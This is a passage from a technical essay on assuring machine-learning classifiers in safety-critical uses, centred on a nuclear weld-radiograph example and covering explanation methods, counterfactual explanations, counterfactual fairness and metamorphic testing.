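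The theorem is weaker than it may sound. The explanation might be wrong about only one input in a billion. Even a network with millions of parameters would be simple in Rao's sense if it had learned a rule that a short program could reproduce exactly. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs.

Rao also concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error in those explanations. *The Explainability Trilemma*, an edition of the assurance newsletter Burden of Proof, applies this to safety cases and points out that the errors might all lie outside the operating conditions. For example, an explanation of a model that reads retinal scans might be wrong only for combinations of measurements that no real eye could produce, which wouldn't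 matter to a clinic.

The newsletter recommends that a safety case state how much error the developers have accepted, which inputs they expect, and how they will notice if the inputs change. An explanation of the weld classifier that was accurate for thin pipes would need checking again before the plant used the classifier on thick ones. The developers could check it only by comparing it with the classifier's outputs on films of thick pipes. They would then rely on tests to justify the explanation, when the reason for wanting an explanation was that tests weren't enough.

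### When explanations disagree

If LIME and SHAP highlight different parts of the same radiograph, the radiographer can't tell from the heat maps which one to believe. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, 21 of whom said they had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on models that process tables, text and images.

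The disagreement was severe for a model that sorted news articles by topic. Krishna and colleagues took the 11 words that each method ranked as most important and counted how many appeared in the same position in two methods' lists. For most pairs of methods, under 10% did. This measure is strict, because if one method puts an extra word at the top and moves the others down, the two lists share ten of their 11 words but have none in the same position. When order was ignored, one pair of methods agreed on 61% of the words.

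The results for images depended on which methods the researchers compared. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that treats the model as a black box, ranked patches of an image in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which calculate how the output responds to changes in individual pixels, produced practically unrelated rankings, with a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

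The best defence of the methods is that they calculate different quantities, so two methods can disagree and both be correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that every method depends on choices about what counts as a missing feature, what to compare the input with, and which nearby inputs to consider, and that these choices determine what it calculates. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. A company that includes a heat map in its safety case would still have to explain which quantity the map shows and why that quantity matters for the claim.

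*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another response, which is to train the model so that explanation methods agree more often. It treats explanations as signals to use alongside debugging, validation and verification. That use is sensible, but agreement produced by training would be weak evidence in a safety case, because two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

Explanations can also change when the decision doesn't. Patel trained a model to predict from census data whether people earned over $50,000, then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. He explained the same 120 predictions before and after. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for between 0.8% and 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, the prediction stayed the same while SHAP's figure for age changed by more than it normally would between repeated runs.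 LIME's results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's when Patel repeated a calculation.

Some of the change in SHAP's figures was legitimate, because the model was effectively receiving a different age. The order of the features barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. A bank that tells a customer which factors mattered most could probably accept this, but it would be a problem for a company that relied on the exact figure for age.

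*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) applied one explanation method, SHAP, to pairs of different models that made the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the pairs, SHAP ranked the features in substantially different orders, with a correlation below 0.5. In the paper's example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but SHAP gives the most weight to prior convictions for one and to age for the other.

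Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, so this doesn't show that SHAP is unfaithful. It does support the worry about test scores, because two models that agree on every test case but depend on different features may disagree on a case that nobody tested. It also means that a company can't reuse an old model's explanations for its replacement, even if the two models' test results are identical.

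### Checking whether a heat map is faithful

A heat map can look convincing to an expert without being faithful. If the bright region covers a tumour, a radiologist will probably think the model has found the tumour, but the model may have used something else. One way to check is to delete regions of the image from brightest to dimmest and measure the model's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall faster than it does when regions are deleted at random.

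In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied this test to a model that classified breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They scored each test from 0 to 1, where a lower score means that the model's confidence fell faster. When they painted over the regions in black, the explanation methods' heat maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358, hardly better than random deletion, which scored 0.355. When they made the network ignore the deleted regions in its calculations, the two best methods scored 0.336 and random deletion scored 0.512.

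Poolpol and colleagues think that the black squares disrupted the model wherever they were placed because they looked so unlike real scans. This would affect weld films too, so a tester who used only black squares could wrongly reject a good heat map. However, the same two heat-map methods were the top two with every way of deleting regions, although their order varied. The study covered a single model, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Its results still make it hard to accept a heat map as evidence just because a radiographer finds it convincing, or because it passed one test of faithfulness.

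### Looking inside the network

LIME and KernelSHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out what the parts of a network compute. They might find a group of internal values that rise whenever a film shows a round pore, then suppress those values and see whether the classifier stops flagging pores. If it does, they have better evidence than a heat map gives, because they have changed the suspected cause and seen the effect.

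Research of this kind can identify some of the features a network represents and some of the steps it takes, but as of 2026 it doesn't fully explain how a large network behaves. This matters for safety because the part she found may not be the only one involved. The classifier could have a second route to the same decision that responds to the serial number, and suppressing the values for pores wouldn't reveal it.

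No regulator appears to accept an analysis of a network's internals as sufficient evidence for approval. A UK nuclear company could include one in its safety case, but it would have to justify both the classifier and the method of analysis to inspectors who have no agreed standard for judging either. For now, such an analysis is probably most useful to developers looking for faults to fix or tests to run.

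### Validation instead of explanation

If explanations are this hard to trust, regulators could focus on better testing. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that validation, meaning ensuring that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, should be central to AI regulation. They want validation before and after a system enters service, and independent bodies to evaluate high-risk systems. They also worry that a misleading explanation can do harm, because it may lead people to trust a system's advice without checking it.

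People who think safety assurance doesn't require explanations often compare AI with medicines. Doctors had good reason to prescribe aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it worked. The philosopher Alex John London has used this comparison to defend accurate but opaque AI in medicine. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues also favour thorough validation over current explanation methods in healthcare.

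The comparison with aspirin shows that people can have good grounds for relying on something they can't explain, but it fits the weld classifier less well. Every aspirin tablet contains the compound tested in the trials, whereas retraining can change the classifier's response to every film. Patients and doctors also tend to notice when a painkiller doesn't work, but a defective weld that the classifier has cleared may go unnoticed for years. A credit model is closer to aspirin, because the lender finds out fairly soon which customers have stopped paying.

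Rare failures are also difficult to test for, because the plant has too few defective films to demonstrate a very low miss rate. More films from the same source wouldn't expose a shortcut. The newsgroup classifier, for example, would still have scored about 94% however many messages with the same headers it was tested on.

But validation can involve much more than measuring accuracy. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers on certification and treated explainability as one of six main topics. The others included robustness, or whether a model keeps working when its inputs vary, and estimating the uncertainty of its outputs. They found that no method for certifying machine learning existed at the time, so research on these other topics had not solved the problem either. Still, their review makes it hard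 to argue that regulators must require explanations simply because accuracy scores aren't enough.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel think developers should have to invest in explainability where the cost is reasonable and the benefits are significant, so that validation doesn't become an excuse for opacity. This seems about right for a safety case. An explanation that costs little and might reveal that a model relies on a shortcut is worth having, even if it is too unreliable to support any claim.

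### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that developers should use models that are interpretable by design for high-stakes decisions, and that explaining a black box afterwards is a poor substitute. Lundberg and Lee similarly write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. If a bank uses a formula that subtracts 30 points for a missed payment, nobody needs separate software to explain how a missed payment affects the score, or has to check whether that explanation is faithful.

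A readable model can still be wrong, as a rule that flags only round spots would be, so it needs testing as much as a neural network does. A model with a simple form can also be hard to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody could be expected to follow a prediction that depends on hundreds or thousands of features, even if they could inspect every weight.

The usual objection to Rudin's view is that complex models are often more accurate. Krishna and colleagues say this is why post-hoc explanations attract so much interest. If a network catches 90 of every 100 defective welds and a readable model catches 85, choosing the readable one means missing five more defects. Rudin denies that this trade-off is necessary, especially for data that come in meaningful columns such as income and age. Developers can settle the question for each use by building both kinds of model and comparing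 them.

Rudin's position is harder to defend for images. A validator can interpret a column for missed payments but not the brightness of one pixel out of a million, so a readable formula over pixels would be useless. Some interpretable models instead compare parts of an image with stored examples, and could show a radiographer that a mark resembles a known pore. She could dispute that comparison more easily than a heat map. However, if a network computes the similarity, she can see which example it selected but not why it rated the two as alike.

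The weld system could use a readable model for part of the job. A network would find and measure each defect, and a published rule about size and type would determine whether it was actionable. An inspector could read the rule and compare the measurements with laboratory results. But if the network missed a defect, the rule would not be applied to it, and the film would be cleared without a readable explanation.

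Whichever approach they prefer, people assessing the weld classifier want to know whether its decisions depend on the weld or on something irrelevant, such as the serial number in the corner. They can investigate this without examining the model's internals. A tester could remove the serial number from 500 films, change nothing else, and count how many decisions change.

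## Three meanings of counterfactual

A counterfactual question is about what would happen if something were different. For example, a tester might remove the serial number from 500 films and count how many decisions change. In machine learning, "counterfactual" refers to at least three kinds of question. Each requires different information to answer, and a correct answer to one can be a wrong answer to another.

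Suppose the weld classifier has cleared a single film. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the film that would have changed the output. To find one, an analyst starts with the alternative output ("flagged") and searches for a change that would produce it. The analyst might find that the classifier would have flagged the film if its dark mark had been half a millimetre longer.

A counterfactual test starts from the change instead. It consists of two inputs that differ in one chosen respect and a statement, made in advance, of how their outputs should compare. The tester chooses to remove the serial number, records that the decision should stay the same, and runs the classifier on both versions of the film. If the decision changes, the classifier has failed. A search for an explanation has no pass or fail result, because the half-millimetre only shows where the classifier's decision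 boundary is, and nobody has specified where it should be.

A causal counterfactual is about events in the world. After a leak, an investigator might ask whether the classifier would have flagged the weld if the radiographer had used a longer exposure. A longer exposure could have changed several things about the film at once, so the investigator needs a causal model (a set of assumptions about what affects what) as well as the classifier.

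### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to explain automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells her that it would have agreed if she had earned £45,000. To find such a statement, a program looks for a changed input x′ that solves

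arg min over x′, max over λ, of  λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f is the trained model and y′ is the output that the person wanted. The squared term measures how far the model's output for the changed input is from y′, and d measures how far the changed input is from the original. The two terms trade off against each other. If the program leaves the input unchanged, d is zero but the output is still wrong. Changing the input drastically can produce any output, but it makes d large.

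The number λ sets how much the output matters compared with the distance. The program solves the problem with one value of λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. The program can get stuck on a mediocre solution, so Wachter and colleagues started it from several random points and kept the best result.

This search is much like training a model, except that it adjusts the data instead of the model's weights. The same software can do both, which makes the search efficient for neural networks. But it then uses the network's internals to calculate how to change the data. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, point out that someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs can still search, but may find it very difficult to get good results efficiently.

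Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a sensible first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies. It is the median distance between the records' values for that feature and the feature's median. Dividing the change in feature k by MADₖ makes the change count for less if the feature varies a lot. Summing absolute rather than squared differences favours explanations that change only a few features, which people find easier to follow.

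They showed how much the choice of distance matters with a single small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For each student, they looked for the closest inputs that would have produced an average predicted grade. One white student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, and the network put him slightly above average. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two valid values, the counterfactual lowered his grade average to 1.5 and barely changed his exam score. With the scaled distance above, his grade average stayed at 3.1 and his exam score fell to 34. For another student, the plain distance produced a grade average of 8.4, far above any real one.

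The explanations for the black students also changed their race to white. Wachter and colleagues took this as evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. They also warned that an explanation that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race was irrelevant, because the search returns only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

### An explanation for the applicant

Wachter and colleagues interpreted the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as containing no legally binding right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, a non-binding passage. They proposed that organisations should give people counterfactual explanations anyway, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions. They argued that companies could do this without having to disclose trade secrets or describe a network with millions of parameters to a layperson.

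They wanted explanations to serve the person affected by a decision, not to certify that a system is safe. An explanation should help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and tell her what she could change to get a better result next time.

The last aim works only if the bank keeps the same model until she applies again. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) makes this point in a review of 39 papers on methods for finding such explanations. On bias, Wachter and colleagues wrote that large-scale statistical analysis was likely to work better for finding systematic problems than explanations of individual decisions.

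### A film with two features

Suppose the weld classifier were simple enough to write down. It measures the length L of a defect in millimetres and the contrast C of the film, on some scale for how strongly the light and dark areas differ. It then calculates

score = 2L + C − 5

and flags the film if the score is zero or above. A film with L = 1.5 and C = 1 scores 3 + 1 − 5 = −1, so the classifier clears it.

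Adding 0.5 to the length would bring the score to zero, and so would adding 1 to the contrast. Which change is smaller depends on how distance is measured. If a millimetre of length counts the same as one unit of contrast, the length change is smaller. But if lengths typically vary by 0.5 and contrasts by 2, and the program divides each change by that feature's spread, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, the contrast change is smaller.

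| Change to the film | New score | Unscaled distance | Distance divided by typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5 to length | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Add 1 to contrast | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The classifier, the film and the decision are the same in both columns, so the explanations differ only because the distance measure differs. For a formula like this, the scaled search always picks the feature with the largest weight multiplied by spread. Here that is contrast, at 1 × 2 = 2, compared with 2 × 0.5 = 1 for length.

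Minimizing squared distance tends to spread a change over every feature, which gives two more explanations. The unscaled version adds 0.4 to length and 0.2 to contrast, and the scaled version adds 0.1 to length and 0.8 to contrast. All four explanations are true in the sense that each change would have brought the score to zero. A real film with a million pixels would have far more such explanations.

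The example also shows why the program has to keep raising λ. With λ at 1 and the unscaled distance from the table, the best solution adds only 0.375 mm to the length. The score rises to −0.25 and the classifier still clears the film, because adding the remaining 0.125 mm would increase the distance by more than it would reduce the squared term. With λ at 10, the program adds 0.4875 mm and the score reaches −0.025. A program that must flip the decision can aim for a target just above zero.

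Artelt and Hammer note that calculating the spreads requires the training data, so a tester who has only the classifier can't use this distance. Even with the data, the tester has to decide which films to include. If the developers trained the classifier on films from many plants, contrast might well have a spread of 2. Among films from a single plant that controls its film processing tightly, the spread might be 0.2. The contrast change would then have a distance of 1 / 0.2 = 5, and length would be the explanation again.

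Wachter and colleagues drew on David Lewis, who argued in the 1970s that a counterfactual statement is true if its "then" clause holds in the closest possible world where its "if" clause is true. Lewis never fully specified what makes one world closer than another, and he admitted that this was the weak spot of his theory, according to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020).

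### Why an inspector should care about contrast

An inspector who saw only the length explanation would probably be reassured, because the classifier cleared a short defect and would have flagged a longer one, as a weld classifier should.

The contrast explanation describes the same decision but is much less reassuring. Contrast depends on the exposure, the film type and how the plant develops the film, none of which affects whether the metal fused. The formula flags a defect only if its length is at least (5 − C)/2, which is 1 mm at a contrast of 3, 2 mm at a contrast of 1 and 2.5 mm at a contrast of 0. If a defect of 1.8 mm is actionable, the classifier will catch it at a contrast of 3 and miss it at a contrast of 1. A plant that switched to a cheaper developing process could start missing defects without any change in its welding or its classifier.

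This gives the inspector specific things to ask for, such as a minimum contrast in the operating conditions, or a separate check that rejects flat films before the classifier reads them. If the developers had used the unscaled distance, she might never have thought to ask for these. They could have chosen it without meaning to mislead her, since it is the simplest choice.

But the contrast explanation doesn't establish whether the 1.5 mm defect was dangerous, so it can't show whether clearing the film was a mistake. It also doesn't show how many of the plant's films have a contrast as low as 1. And it relies on raising the contrast while the measured length stays the same, which may be impossible with a real film.

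### What would have happened in the world

A radiographer who retook the film with better contrast might see more of the defect, because its faint ends would stand out from the background. Changing C in the world would then change L as well.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's standard three-step method for calculating a causal counterfactual. First, abduction uses the observed data to infer the unobserved background facts. Then action sets the variable of interest to its new value. Finally, prediction calculates everything that follows from that change, with the background facts held fixed.

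To apply this to the film, the investigator needs an equation for how contrast, C, affects measured length, L. Suppose it is L = U + 0.5C, where U is a fixed property of the weld.

1. Abduction: the film had L = 1.5 and C = 1, so U = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.
2. Action: set the contrast to 1.5.
3. Prediction: the measured length becomes 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, and the score becomes 3.5 + 1.5 − 5 = 0.

The classifier would have flagged the weld if the radiographer had raised the contrast by 0.5. The counterfactual explanation gave the required increase as 1. Both figures are right. They differ because the explanation holds the measured length at 1.5, while the causal calculation lets it grow as the contrast rises.

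The causal answer depends on the equation being correct. If contrast has no effect on measured length, the radiographer would need the full increase of 1. Querying the classifier cannot show which equation is correct, because the equation describes how X-ray film behaves. Someone would have to photograph the same welds at several exposures and measure the marks.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. One use of their explanations is to help people spot errors in their records, which doesn't require a causal model because mistyping someone's income doesn't change her age. They also thought it would be extremely hard to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. In another of their examples, a network estimates women's risk of diabetes, and one woman is told that her score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. This explanation describes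 how the network behaves, but it doesn't assure her that bringing her insulin to that level would affect her health.

The gap matters most when people act on an explanation. Verma and colleagues give the example of an applicant who could get a loan by earning a new degree. She would be older by the time she finished, so a realistic explanation has to change her age too. Some of the methods they review add such requirements to the search, such as ruling out changes to features that a person can't change, or penalising combinations of features unlike any in the training data.

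A counterfactual test requires less causal knowledge than the investigator needs, but it does require some. A tester who removes a serial number assumes, very safely, that the number has no bearing on the weld. A tester who brightens a film with image software has less reason to expect the same decision if no real exposure could produce the result. The way testers produce their pairs therefore affects what the test can show.

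### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Freiesleben mentions a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier classified as a rifle. Attackers can find such inputs by solving the same problem that Wachter and colleagues solve to find counterfactual explanations, which has led to a long argument about whether adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are the same thing.

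Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial change essentially "a counterfactual by a different name", though they think the usual distance functions are badly chosen and the results often unlike any real image. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, go further and treat the two as formally equivalent. They say the difference is whether the changed features mean anything to people. People can understand an extra £15,000 of income, but not small changes to 3,000 pixel values.

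Freiesleben disagrees, because an adversarial example must be an input that the model gets wrong, and a counterfactual explanation need not be. His example is a classifier of handwritten digits that is always right. It has no adversarial examples, but one can still look for the smallest change to a 3 that would make the classifier answer 9. The result is a counterfactual explanation, a picture of a 9 that looks a lot like the original 3. He adds, as a smaller difference, that an explanation should use the closest input that changes the output, whereas an attacker can accept one a little further away.

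*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for finding counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. This is compatible with Freiesleben's argument, since one method can find both even if they are different. His distinction is also more useful for safety, because it depends on the correct answer as well as the model's.

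Raising the contrast of the two-feature film from 1 to 2 makes the classifier flag it. Whether the altered film is an adversarial example depends on whether the 1.5 mm defect in the weld is harmless. If a laboratory finds that it is, the classifier is wrong about the altered film, which is therefore adversarial. If the defect is actionable, the classifier is right about the altered film and wrong about the original. This is a hard case because the search program uses the same numbers either way and has no access to the laboratory's finding.

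A counterfactual test reveals more about this pair. Both films show the same weld, so the tester writes down in advance that the decision should be the same at both contrasts. The decisions differ, so the tester knows that at least one is wrong before anyone cuts the weld open.

With raw images, a search for an explanation will often find an adversarial example instead. Freiesleben's explanation is that realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. The nearest input with a different output is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs. A search over the pixels of a weld film could easily return the same film with faint noise added. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals needed further research before anyone could rely on them to explain decisions about images.

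### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis of the two-feature example would vary each input in turn and show that the score rises by 2 for each millimetre of length and by 1 for each unit of contrast. Analysts often plot the output against one feature, in a graph that Verma and colleagues call a dependence plot.

A counterfactual explanation gives only the point where the decision flips, not a general rule. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, give the example of Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 and would have got his loan if he had earned $35,000. He can't tell from this how much each feature contributed to his score, or whether his years of employment matter only for people who earn less than $34,000.

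A general rule doesn't reliably show what would flip the decision either. White and d'Avila Garcez examined LIME's explanations of a model that classifies iris flowers. In about 20% of them, the output of LIME's local formula differed from the model's probability by more than 0.4. Using those formulas to work out where the decision would change could therefore give badly wrong answers. Their own method, CLEAR, first finds the real flip point for each feature by moving that feature in regular steps while holding the others fixed. It then reports how far its fitted formula misses those points.

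A sensitivity analysis can be harder to tell from a counterfactual test. Suppose a tester takes the film with the 1.5 mm defect, varies its contrast from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, and records the classifier's decisions. The classifier clears the film at contrasts up to 1.5 and flags it from 2 upwards. If the tester only wanted to see how contrast affects the decision, this is a sensitivity analysis, and the change at 2 is neither good nor bad.

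If the tester had written down beforehand that the decision should stay the same at every contrast between 1 and 3, because the plant's films fall in that range, the same nine results would be a failed test. The tester has to write this requirement before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could easily decide afterwards that only contrasts between 2 and 4 mattered and report a pass.

### Counterfactual fairness

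Kusner and colleagues call a model counterfactually fair if its predictions about a person would be the same had that person belonged to a different group, such as another race or sex. This is a requirement, like the expectation in a counterfactual test, but they define it with a causal counterfactual, in which everything that depends on the person's group changes too.

Testers often use a simpler version. Fairness tools for black-box models commonly include a flip test, which *ComplAI* (2022) describes as checking whether the model would treat a data point differently if its protected attribute had a different value. In the most literal form of the test, the tester changes only the entry for race in each record and counts the decisions that change.

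An example from Kusner and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. A car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. The insurer can see the car's colour and the driver's race, but not the driver's aggression.

In a hypothetical example, let A be 1 for the race that prefers red cars and 0 for everyone else, let U be the driver's aggression, and let X = A + U be how red the car is. The true risk is U. A driver with A = 1 and U = 2 has a car with X = 3.

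- One insurer ignores race and predicts a risk of half of X, which is 1.5. Changing the race in the driver's record has no effect, so this model passes the literal flip test. But if the driver had been of another race, X would have been 2 and the prediction 1. The model penalises the driver for race by way of the car, so it is unfair.
- Another insurer predicts X − A, which is 2, the driver's true risk. Changing only the race in the record raises the prediction to 3, so this model fails the literal flip test. But if the driver had been of another race, X would have been 2 and A would have been 0, and the prediction would still have been 2. The model is fair.

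The literal flip test gives the wrong answer for both models. Kusner and colleagues proved that, in linear models with this causal structure, predicting from colour alone is unfair, while predicting from both colour and race is fair. An insurer may be unable to use the fair model, because anti-discrimination laws can forbid using race as an input.

The result also depends on the causal assumptions. If people of that race did drive more aggressively, the correct calculation would be different, and the insurer can't find out which assumptions are true by querying either model. Kusner and colleagues treat checking the assumptions as a separate task and don't attempt it in their paper.

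Testers can change more than one entry without a causal model. *FlipTest* (2019) describes a method that uses a mathematical technique called optimal transport to pair members of one group with similar members of the other, then compares the model's outputs for each pair. On a model that predicted law students' grades, the method gave nearly identical results to counterfactuals from a causal model. This is encouraging for testers without a causal model, but the one in the comparison was itself a set of assumptions about how race and gender relate to grades and exam scores, so the two methods could agree and both be wrong about the students.

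## How a counterfactual test is designed and run

A tester can sometimes tell that a program is wrong without knowing the right answer. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, showed how to do this by running the program more than once. In one example, a program finds the shortest route between two points in a network. It reports a distance of 34 from point c to point a, which would be hard to confirm if the network were large, so the tester runs it again from a to c. If every link works in both directions, the two distances must be equal, and the program has a fault if they differ. If they are equal, the program may still be wrong, because it could have made the same mistake both ways.

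A metamorphic relation is the rule that connects the two outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) divides it into a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, and counts a fault only when the inputs meet the first and the outputs violate the second. For example, if a test expects the distance between two points to be the same in both directions, a network with one-way links doesn't meet the input condition, so unequal distances don't indicate a fault.

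In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted this idea for language models in CheckList, a method and software tool that tests a model using only its inputs and outputs. They credit metamorphic testing for two of its test types. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should leave the output the same. For example, a model that judges the mood of a tweet about an airline should give the same answer if the tester replaces "Cuba" with "Canada". In a directional expectation test, the change should affect the output in a stated way. If the tester adds "You are lame." to the tweet, the model shouldn't rate it as more positive. Neither test needs labelled tweets, because the tester only compares the model's outputs with each other.

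### Choosing what to change

A test result is useful in a safety case only if it is evidence for or against one of the case's claims. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, part of its guidance on assuring autonomous systems, calls for developers to provide evidence that a trained model meets its safety requirements in every defined operating scenario. Suppose the plant's procedure lets radiographers use an exposure up to 20% below normal. The company measured the weld classifier's detection rate on films taken at normal exposure, so its safety case also has to claim that the classifier's decisions don't depend on exposure within the permitted range.

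The tester then lists the factors that should and shouldn't affect the output. Nuclear inspection already has a procedure for this. ENIQ, a European network of inspection specialists, uses the term "influential parameter" in its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) for anything that might affect an inspection's outcome. The few that affect it significantly are essential parameters, and engineers must define the range within which each can vary. For conventional inspections, they can often identify these parameters by physical reasoning. In *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), ENIQ expects them to rely more on experiments when a trained model analyses the data. A counterfactual test is one such experiment. The tester lists exposure because it might affect the output, and the test helps establish whether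 it does for this classifier.

Part of the list for the weld classifier could look like this:

| Change to the film | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the serial number | Same decision | The number has no bearing on the weld |
| Reduce the exposure by 20% | Same decision | The weld is the same and the procedure allows it |
| Turn the film upside down | Same decision | The defect is equally serious either way up |
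| Lengthen the defect | Score does not fall | A longer defect of the same type is at least as serious |
| Replace the defect with sound metal | "Flagged" becomes "cleared" | Nothing is left to flag |

Testers seem to find more bugs when they work from a structured list. CheckList gives them a grid of test types and model abilities, such as coping with typing errors or understanding negation. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

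### Stating the relation

Most relations require the output either to stay the same or to move in a stated direction. If f is the model's score, x the original input and x′ the changed one, the two relations are

- stay the same: |f(x′) − f(x)| < ε
- do not fall: f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε

where ε is a tolerance for differences too small to matter. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, use relations like these for models that predict patients' risk on a scale from 0 to 1. If the tester adds ten years to a patient's age, the predicted risk of death may not fall by more than 0.01. If the tester changes only the recorded ethnicity, the risk of sepsis has to stay within 0.05 of its original value.

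The tester must also decide whether to compare scores or decisions. If the weld classifier flags films that score 0.5 or more, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the decision despite being within a tolerance of 0.05. A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 is well outside the tolerance, but the film is still flagged. Radiographers act on the decision, so the exposure claim is about decisions. The natural measure is therefore the flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the decision changes. Scores are still worth recording because they show which decisions nearly changed.

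A classifier that gave every film the same high score would satisfy the relations in the first four rows of the table. At least one relation therefore has to require the output to change, as the one in the last row does.

If a relation is wrong, a model that behaves correctly can fail the test. Wu and colleagues propose five checks to prevent this: finding a clinical guideline that supports the relation, asking clinicians to review it, confirming its direction in real patient data, keeping the change within physiological limits, and classifying the relation formally. They hadn't yet done the clinical review or the check against patient data when they ran their pilot. One relation in the pilot was that higher resting blood pressure shouldn't lower the predicted risk of heart disease. They accept that this may not hold for every group of patients.

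In *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) screen relations for testing neural networks that imitate physical simulations. For a network that predicts the flow of air around a wing, they reject a relation that is valid only for incompressible fluids. They point out that if nobody has recorded when a relation applies, a failed test could mean that the model is wrong, the relation is invalid in those conditions, the change produced a physically impossible input, or the tolerance is too strict.

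They also require the tolerance to be larger than the measurement error. For weld films, the equivalent of that error is how often the decision changes between two films of the same weld taken at the same exposure, since the films will differ slightly in grain, position and developing. Suppose the tester takes such repeat films of 200 welds and the decision differs for 3 of them, or 1.5%. With a tolerance of 1%, the classifier would probably fail a test in which the tester had changed nothing. A tolerance of 3% is more reasonable, provided the company can also justify it on safety grounds.

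Li and colleagues record each relation on a card, along with its basis, preconditions, tolerance and exclusions. A card for the exposure test might contain:

- Claim: the classifier's decision on a weld does not depend on exposure between the normal value and 20% below it.
- Pair: two films of the same weld, one at each end of that range.
- Factors to keep the same: the weld, the position of the X-ray source, the type of film and the developing process.
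- Relation: the classifier makes the same decision on both films.
- Allowance: a flip rate of 3%. The claim fails if the whole 95% interval for the flip rate is above 3%, and passes if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.
- Exclusions: pairs in which the film or the source has moved by more than a set distance.

### Making pairs from tables and text

Tables are the easiest inputs to change, because the tester only edits an entry. In their pilot on heart disease records, Wu and colleagues added 15 to each patient's resting blood pressure and excluded anyone whose new value was below 80 or above 220. The typical error with tables is an impossible combination of values, like the 22-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job. Limits on single entries can't catch this. Testers can reduce the problem by changing related entries together, as Wu and colleagues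 do in a proposed sepsis test that raises the heart rate and lowers the blood pressure.

Their pilot also shows why a report should give the number of excluded pairs. Wu and colleagues deliberately introduced a fault by reversing the sign of every blood pressure, so that 130 became −130, and retrained the models. The standard measure of how well the models ranked patients changed by at most 0.007, so it gave almost no sign of the fault. All 61 test patients fell outside the permitted range, which left no pairs to test, and the results table shows a violation rate of 0%, which looks like a perfect score. Someone who noticed that all 61 pairs had been excluded would have found the fault.

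CheckList offers two ways to make pairs from text. The tester can write a template with blanks for, say, a negation, a verb and a noun. Five negations, four verbs and ten nouns give 200 sentences. A language model can suggest more words for the tester to sort. The tester can also apply a standard change to existing text, such as swapping two neighbouring letters to imitate a typing error.

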